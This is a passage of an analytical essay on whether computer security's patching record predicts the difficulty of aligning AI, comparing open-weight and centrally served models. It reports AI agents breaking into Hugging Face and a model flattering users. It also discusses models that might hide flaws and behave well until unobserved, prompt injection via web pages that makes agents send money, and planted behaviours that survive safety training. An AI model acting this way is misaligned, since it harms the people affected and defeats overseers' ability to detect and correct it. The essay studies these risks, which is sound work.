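Zingg and colleagues accept that this research has also helped developers protect closed models. However, inputs that break an open model sometimes also break a closed one. A published attack on an open model therefore helps providers of served models prepare, and they can usually act on it within days or weeks. The attack still works on every unrepaired copy of the open model.

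Anyone with a copy of the model can also repair it without waiting for the developer. A company can train its copy to refuse certain requests, and some methods can correct a few outdated facts in minutes. Someone who speaks a language with little written material online can improve the model's command of that language. These repairs require technical skill, and people who train the model for another purpose may accidentally weaken its safeguards.

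The owner of a copy of an open model can also refuse a bad update, because the copy changes only when its owner changes it. ChatGPT's users could not decline the flattering version of GPT-4o. Unlike a snapshot, the copy has no retirement date.

No one can cut off access to a model whose weights are public. When the US government restricted Fable 5, companies around the world lost a model they had built into their products, but users of open models were unaffected. This protection is incomplete, because an open model gradually falls behind newer ones and its users still depend on someone to train the next one. But for a foreign government or a hospital, an older model that keeps working may be worth more than a better one that can be withdrawn within hours.

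Open models can also help defenders in an emergency. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a system that stops one attack can help to stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI called this overstated and said that companies should not publish dangerous capabilities. He pointed out that a hospital can't change its methods in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Few hospitals have engineers who can put a new model to work during an attack, as Hugging Face does.

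## Does computer security's record carry over to AI alignment?

The difference between installed software and served models gives optimists about alignment a way to discount computer security's bad record. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Computer security has a bad record largely because owners don't install patches that already exist.
2. The provider of a centrally served model delivers each fix itself, so this cause of failure disappears.
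3. In other respects, an AI model's flaws are no harder to find and repair than those of ordinary software.
4. The record therefore makes alignment look harder than it is.

The conclusion doesn't follow without the third step, which is easy to leave out. If a model's flaws are much harder to repair than a program's, the extra repair time could exceed the time saved on delivery.

### How much of the record comes from uninstalled patches?

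Faster delivery helps only where a working patch exists. It doesn't stop attackers who exploit a flaw before the patch comes out or who find a way around it. The share of failures that central serving would prevent therefore depends on when attacks happen.

*M-Trends 2026* (2026), an annual report from Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins, gives the mean time from the release of a patch to the first exploitation of the flaw. It was 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative number means that, on average, attackers exploited the flaw before the patch came out, so even an owner who installed every patch on the day of its release would have been too late for the average attack in 2024 and 2025.

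A few flaws that attackers exploited very early can pull this mean down a long way. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth flaw 115 days before it. The mean is

(9 × 5 − 115) / 10 = −7

although immediate patching would have protected owners from the attacks on nine of the ten flaws.

Counting flaws avoids this problem, but the counts disagree. Mandiant examined 138 exploited flaws that became public in 2023 and found that attackers used 97 of them before a patch was available and 41 only afterwards (matthewnichols, 2024, *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends*). *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026), a report for the security company VulnCheck, counted 884 flaws whose first known exploitation came in 2025. Attackers exploited 28.96% of these, or about 256, on or before the day the flaw appeared in the public register of vulnerabilities. The share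 was slightly lower for the first half of 2026 (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*).

| Flaws counted | Number | Exploited before the patch, or by the day of publication | Exploited only later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Became public in 2023 | 138 | 70% | 30% |
| First known exploitation in 2025 | 884 | 29% | 71% |
| First known exploitation in January to June 2026 | 495 | 23% | 77% |

The counts differ partly because they cover different flaws. Mandiant counted only flaws that became public in a single year, so it missed any that attackers first used much later. VulnCheck (2026) counted flaws of any age and reported that fewer than half of the 884 had been registered under a 2025 number.

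VulnCheck also measured from the day of publication instead of the day of the patch. Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine (*Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*, 2026) that the date of publication simplifies a more complex reality, and he notes in his report that some of the flaws exploited on that day were not zero-days. There may also be errors in the other direction, because evidence of an attack can surface long after the attack, so some flaws in the last column may belong in the one before it.

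Optimists are right about many of the flaws in the last column. In the first half of 2026, the median time from publication to known exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. A patch that was available at publication and reached every copy within a day would have arrived long before most of these attacks. But the margin is often smaller. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that in 2023, attackers who waited for the patch were most likely to strike within a month of its release.

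#### Flaws and damage

All these figures count flaws without measuring the damage they caused, so a flaw used to spy on a dozen people counts as much as one that closed hospitals. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. For the first time, it attributed more of the year's zero-days to companies that sell spyware than to traditional state espionage groups. Spyware customers usually target selected people, so a zero-day of this kind may never affect most of the program's users.

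A flaw can also count as a zero-day even if most of its victims could have installed a patch. Mandiant investigated many attacks on SAP NetWeaver, a system that large companies use to run business software. At least four groups probably exploited the flaw before SAP released a patch in April 2025, and Mandiant tracked six more that began afterwards. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026), at least two groups exploited the SharePoint flaw of July 2025 before the patches and three after. In a more extreme case, the US National Security Agency reportedly used EternalBlue for years before Microsoft knew of the flaw, but WannaCry did its damage two months after the patch.

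In other cases, most of the harm happened before a patch was available. Attackers broke into Oracle's E-Business Suite, which companies use for finance and other operations, as early as 9 August 2025, weeks before Oracle had a patch. They stole documents and then demanded money from the victims. VulnCheck reports that 56.4% of the 2025 flaws used in ransomware attacks were discovered because somebody was already exploiting them. That is nearly twice the share for all exploited flaws, but it is based on a small number of flaws and excludes the older ones that ransomware groups still use.

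None of these sources separates the harm done before a patch is released from the harm done afterward. Verizon's figures on unpatched machines suggest that the later harm is large, but nobody can give a reliable percentage for it.

#### Patches that fail, and attackers who return

Some of the harm after a patch's release would have happened even if every owner had installed it, because the patch was faulty. About 7% of the open-source patches in Li and Paxson's study did not fully fix the vulnerability, and neither did the first SharePoint patch.

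Attackers can also come back through a different flaw. Early in 2025, a Chinese espionage group used a zero-day to break into a VPN product, which lets employees connect to their company's network remotely. Within three months it was using a second zero-day in the same product, according to Mandiant. Even if the maker had fully patched the first flaw for every customer within an hour, the group would still have had the second.

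Many intrusions involve no software flaw. Of the break-ins Mandiant investigated in 2025 and could trace to a starting point, 32% began with an exploited flaw and 11% with a phone call, in which the attacker might pose as an employee and ask the help desk to reset a password. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a post introducing Mandiant's report, attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures. Some of those are failures to patch, but software updates can't prevent a caller from deceiving an employee.

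So uninstalled patches explain a good part of the record, though probably not nearly all of it. Better data would not remove another difficulty, which is that Yudkowsky and elspood use the record mainly as evidence that skilled people keep building systems with holes they did not foresee. Each of the 884 flaws in VulnCheck's count is an example, however quickly owners patched it, if they ever did. Even if central delivery had made every flaw in the last column harmless, attackers would still have used about 256 flaws that year before or as they became public.

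### What faster delivery saves

The formula for the exposure window gives an idea of how much central serving helps with a single flaw. Suppose a flaw takes 60 days to detect, 10 to fix and 43 to distribute, the last figure being Verizon's median. The window is

60 + 10 + 43 = 113 days

If the flaw were in a served model and the provider could distribute the fix in one day, the window would be

60 + 10 + 1 = 71 days

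This is 42 days shorter, a reduction of 37%. The saving is always 42 days, so its importance depends mostly on how long detection takes:

| Days to detect | Window with 43 days' distribution | Window with one day's distribution | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58 days | 16 days | 72% |
| 60 | 113 days | 71 days | 37% |
| 400 | 453 days | 411 days | 9% |

Makers who find flaws early therefore gain the most from central delivery, and AI may help them find flaws early. Garrity's later report identified 1,061 flaws that people had found with the help of AI. Attackers were known to have used 14 of them (1.3%), about the same share as for flaws in general, though more attacks may come to light.

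Counting days probably understates the benefit of faster delivery, since attackers can study a patch to learn about the flaw. Suppose each day after the patch is ten times as dangerous as each day before it. The installed program then accumulates 70 + 43 × 10 = 500 units of danger and the served model 70 + 1 × 10 = 80, a reduction of 84%. If attackers already know about the flaw during the first 60 days, as with many zero-days, the reduction is much closer to 37%.

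Unreliable repairs have the opposite effect. Let q be the chance that a fix works and r the number of days it takes to notice that one has failed. If the developers keep trying until a fix works, the average window is

time to detect + (time to fix + time to distribute) / q + r × (1/q − 1)

Suppose that q is 93% for the installed program, in line with Li and Paxson's study, but that only half of all fixes work for the served model. If r is 20 days for both, the average window is about 118 days for the program and 102 for the model, so the model's advantage shrinks from 42 days to about 16. Nobody has measured q for served models, but the experiments on unlearning and safety training suggest that it may be well below 93% for flaws in the weights.

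Customers on old snapshots don't get the provider's fix, although the calculation also assumes that it reaches everyone. Hosting also adds risks, as the theft of Microsoft's signing key showed. The optimists' second step is therefore only partly true.

### Software as the favourable case

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, also compared AI with computer security, but they concluded that software is easier to protect than AI. They asked when publishing research that people could misuse helps defenders more than attackers.

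The question had become pressing in 2019, when OpenAI withheld the largest version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Critics cited practice in computer security, where researchers usually tell the maker about a flaw before telling the public. Aaron Gokaslan, one of two students who rebuilt GPT-2 and published their version, pointed out that the delay for a software flaw was often only about a month, while OpenAI was waiting several months.

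Shevlane and Dafoe thought the comparison with computer security misleading because software flaws are unusually easy to fix. Makers can often write a patch within weeks. The patch fully removes the flaw and reaches users through automatic updates, and on a website it takes effect at once. Defenders can therefore make good use of the information when a researcher publishes a software flaw.

In other fields, people cannot fix flaws remotely. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. He knew of no simple and fully effective protection short of replacing the whole lock system, which someone would have had to do by hand in every building.

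Shevlane and Dafoe expected many cases of AI misuse to resemble the locks. In one case they cite, criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's reliance on recognising one another by voice, which society can't easily give up. Software that detects artificial voices might have to monitor private calls, and it would sometimes misclassify a real person's voice as artificial.

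Attackers can also adapt to detectors. "Defending Against Neural Fake News" presents Grover, a model that writes false news articles, and a detector for its output. Articles that got past the detector were harder to recognise than the rest, unless the detector was also trained on many of them.

The disagreement with the optimists is smaller than it seems, because the two sides compare software with different things. Optimists compare installed programs with served models and notice that the programs are slow to patch. Shevlane and Dafoe compare software with social habits and notice that the software can be patched at all. Served models fall somewhere in between:

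| | Making a fix | Does the fix remove the flaw? | Spreading the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed software | Often days or weeks | Usually | Weeks to years |
| Hosted software | Often days or weeks | Usually | Hours or days |
| Centrally served model | Hours for a new prompt, weeks for retraining | Often only partly | About a day in the provider's own app |
| Trust in a familiar voice | No clear method | Only partly | Probably years |

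Judging by the table, the optimists' third step seems to be the weakest. A served model has the advantage in the last column but not in the middle one. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a weakness is part of a system's foundations or whether a fairly superficial change could remove it. A buffer overflow is superficial in this sense, because adding the missing length check removes it. A jailbreak looks more fundamental, because it exploits the model's ability to follow instructions in ordinary language, which also makes the model useful.

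Their account of software is too favourable in places, since some patches fail and many owners never install the good ones. Their main argument is also about misuse, but in an appendix on accidents they point out that when the technology itself is defective, people can repair it instead of trying to change the world around it. For example, if a text generator tends to produce offensive language, its developers can delay publication until they have fixed it. An alignment flaw is this kind of defect, so it may be easier to deal with than the voice fraud, provided somebody notices it in time.

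### Failures that leave no second try

Patching is a way of learning from failure. In a 2022 essay, Yudkowsky argued that it would not work for an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, because nobody would be left to make the repair. He wrote that people would eventually work out how to align such a system if they had unlimited retries, but he saw the danger as having to succeed on the first attempt where failure could be fatal to everyone.

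Fast delivery may still help if the disaster could happen on any day. Suppose a flaw has a 0.1% chance of causing an irreversible disaster on each day that it exists. The chance of disaster over a window of T days is

1 − 0.999ᵀ

This comes to about 10.7% for 113 days and 6.9% for 71. But the calculation assumes that somebody can detect the flaw before the disaster. If the disaster is the first sign of the flaw, the provider can't write a fix beforehand, so how quickly it could have delivered one makes no difference.

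Supporters of gradual deployment reply that developers don't have to go straight to the critical attempt. OpenAI has argued for years that releasing a series of increasingly capable models lets people discover problems while the stakes are still low. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the technique of training language models on human ratings, answered Yudkowsky's essay in 2022. He agreed that the critical attempt has to succeed but denied that this prevents people from learning from earlier experiments and failures.

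How far this reply goes depends on how many flaws show up early. Suppose that each release reveals half of the flaws that remain, and that developers repair all those they find. After five releases, about 3% of the original flaws are left. Now suppose that 10% of the flaws appear only in a model powerful enough to do irreversible harm. The five releases reveal none of these, and the remainder is

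10% + 90% × 0.5⁵ ≈ 13%

Gradual deployment catches flaws like GPT-4o's flattery, which users could see within days, so most of the flaws that remain are the dangerous ones. Yudkowsky expects gradual deployment to miss the most important flaws, because a capable model might behave well until it no longer had to.

#### Flaws that hide

Computer security offers some evidence on how much longer detection takes when somebody is trying to avoid it. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days. Kutscher gives a median of 122 days for espionage groups and for North Koreans who had taken IT jobs under false identities. The North Korean workers are a suggestive comparison for a misaligned model because they had legitimate access and did ordinary work. In some intrusions with a tool called BRICKSTORM, the attackers stayed for nearly 400 days. Many organisations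 keep their activity logs for only 90 days, so by the time they noticed the intruders, they could no longer find out how the intruders had got in.

An AI company can have the same trouble with its own systems. By OpenAI's account, its agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its agents on 20 July, a week after it ended. OpenAI ran the agents itself, so it could stop them without waiting for anyone to install a patch. This could not shorten the attack, because OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible.

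The dates also give some support to the case for gradual deployment. The attack shows that a served system can do harm before its provider detects it, but this failure still allowed a second try. OpenAI found the cause within days and could act on what it had learned.

### Is training an adversary?

In 2023 Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, raised a separate objection that would apply even if every owner installed every patch at once. He argued that computer security is the wrong reference class for alignment because it deals with opponents who adapt to each defence. Training adjusts a model's weights so that its answers score better, and the mathematics behind it doesn't change to defeat the developers' precautions. Pope pointed out that people in most fields get by without thinking like security engineers. He gave the example of raising children, which he considered a closer parallel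 to training a model.

Pope accepted that users may attack a finished model, and that a misaligned AI would be an adversary. But he thought the main task comes earlier, when developers try to build a model that doesn't exploit loopholes in their instructions. He believed they had made enormous progress on this, mostly by starting from models that had already learned from large amounts of text. One study he cited tested how such models interpret a small set of ambiguous examples. Models with little earlier training tended to rely on superficial shortcuts, while those with much more eventually relied mostly on grammatical features.

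He also doubted that skill at breaking systems identifies experts as reliably in AI as in security. A security researcher who gets into a protected server has clearly broken it, but in alignment there is often no equally clear sign that somebody has found a real failure.

A commenter on LessWrong agreed that training has no intentions but thought this mattered less than Pope supposed. Training searches through possible models for one that scores well, and the model it finds may have intentions, depending on the examples and scoring method the developers chose. The commenter expected most choices to produce a misaligned model, and so thought developers would need a security engineer's caution before they start training. Another reader similarly argued that even if the laws of training aren't "thinking back", the minds they produce might be.

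Pope and his critics therefore disagree mainly about how many of the training methods developers might plausibly use would produce a misaligned model, and neither side had a measurement of this. The answer also affects how strong Coral's argument about rare inputs is, because such inputs matter far more if the trained model is searching for them.

The faulty update to GPT-4o provides some evidence for each side. Training produced the flattery without any attacker, and OpenAI's tests missed it, much as a security team might miss a vulnerability. On the other hand, the model did not conceal the flaw or resist its removal. The experiments in which hidden behaviours survived safety training are also inconclusive, because researchers had planted those behaviours.

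Pope also argued that neural networks tolerate changes that would ruin a rocket or an encryption system, since developers can often swap one component for another and the model still works. A reader objected that rockets also have interchangeable parts, and that random changes damage networks too. Later work on repairs shows that developers can add new training to a model without making it useless, but that a second correction sometimes undoes the first.

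### What carries over for each kind of flaw

Optimists are largely right about served models when a flaw harms the user. The user wants the fix, the provider can deliver it within a day, and few unpatched copies remain. But the record on zero-days still applies. If criminals discover a way to hide instructions in a web page that make an AI agent send them money, they can use it until the provider notices. Faulty repairs may be more common than in software. The record on slow patching also carries over to models on phones or customers' own servers.

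For misuse flaws, the most relevant lesson from computer security is that determined attackers keep finding ways in. Central delivery lets the provider respond quickly, which limits how long each jailbreak is useful but doesn't prevent new ones. Central delivery also helps less once an open-weight model with the same abilities appears. The patching record of installed software is too optimistic a guide to fixing the open-weight model itself, because most owners of installed software at least want the fix.

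Whether computer security's record carries over to alignment depends on whether people can see a flaw in time. If a flaw is visible and does limited harm, as the flattery did, the provider can withdraw the model and try again. Software owners' slowness to install patches is almost irrelevant in that case, so the record overstates the difficulty. If a model hides the flaw, or if its first serious failure is irreversible, there may be no patch to deliver, and slow patching is no reason to discount the record. The relevant evidence from computer security is then how often skilled builders have overlooked a hole that somebody else found. How strongly that evidence counts depends on whether training tends to produce models that look for such holes, a question Pope and his critics left open.
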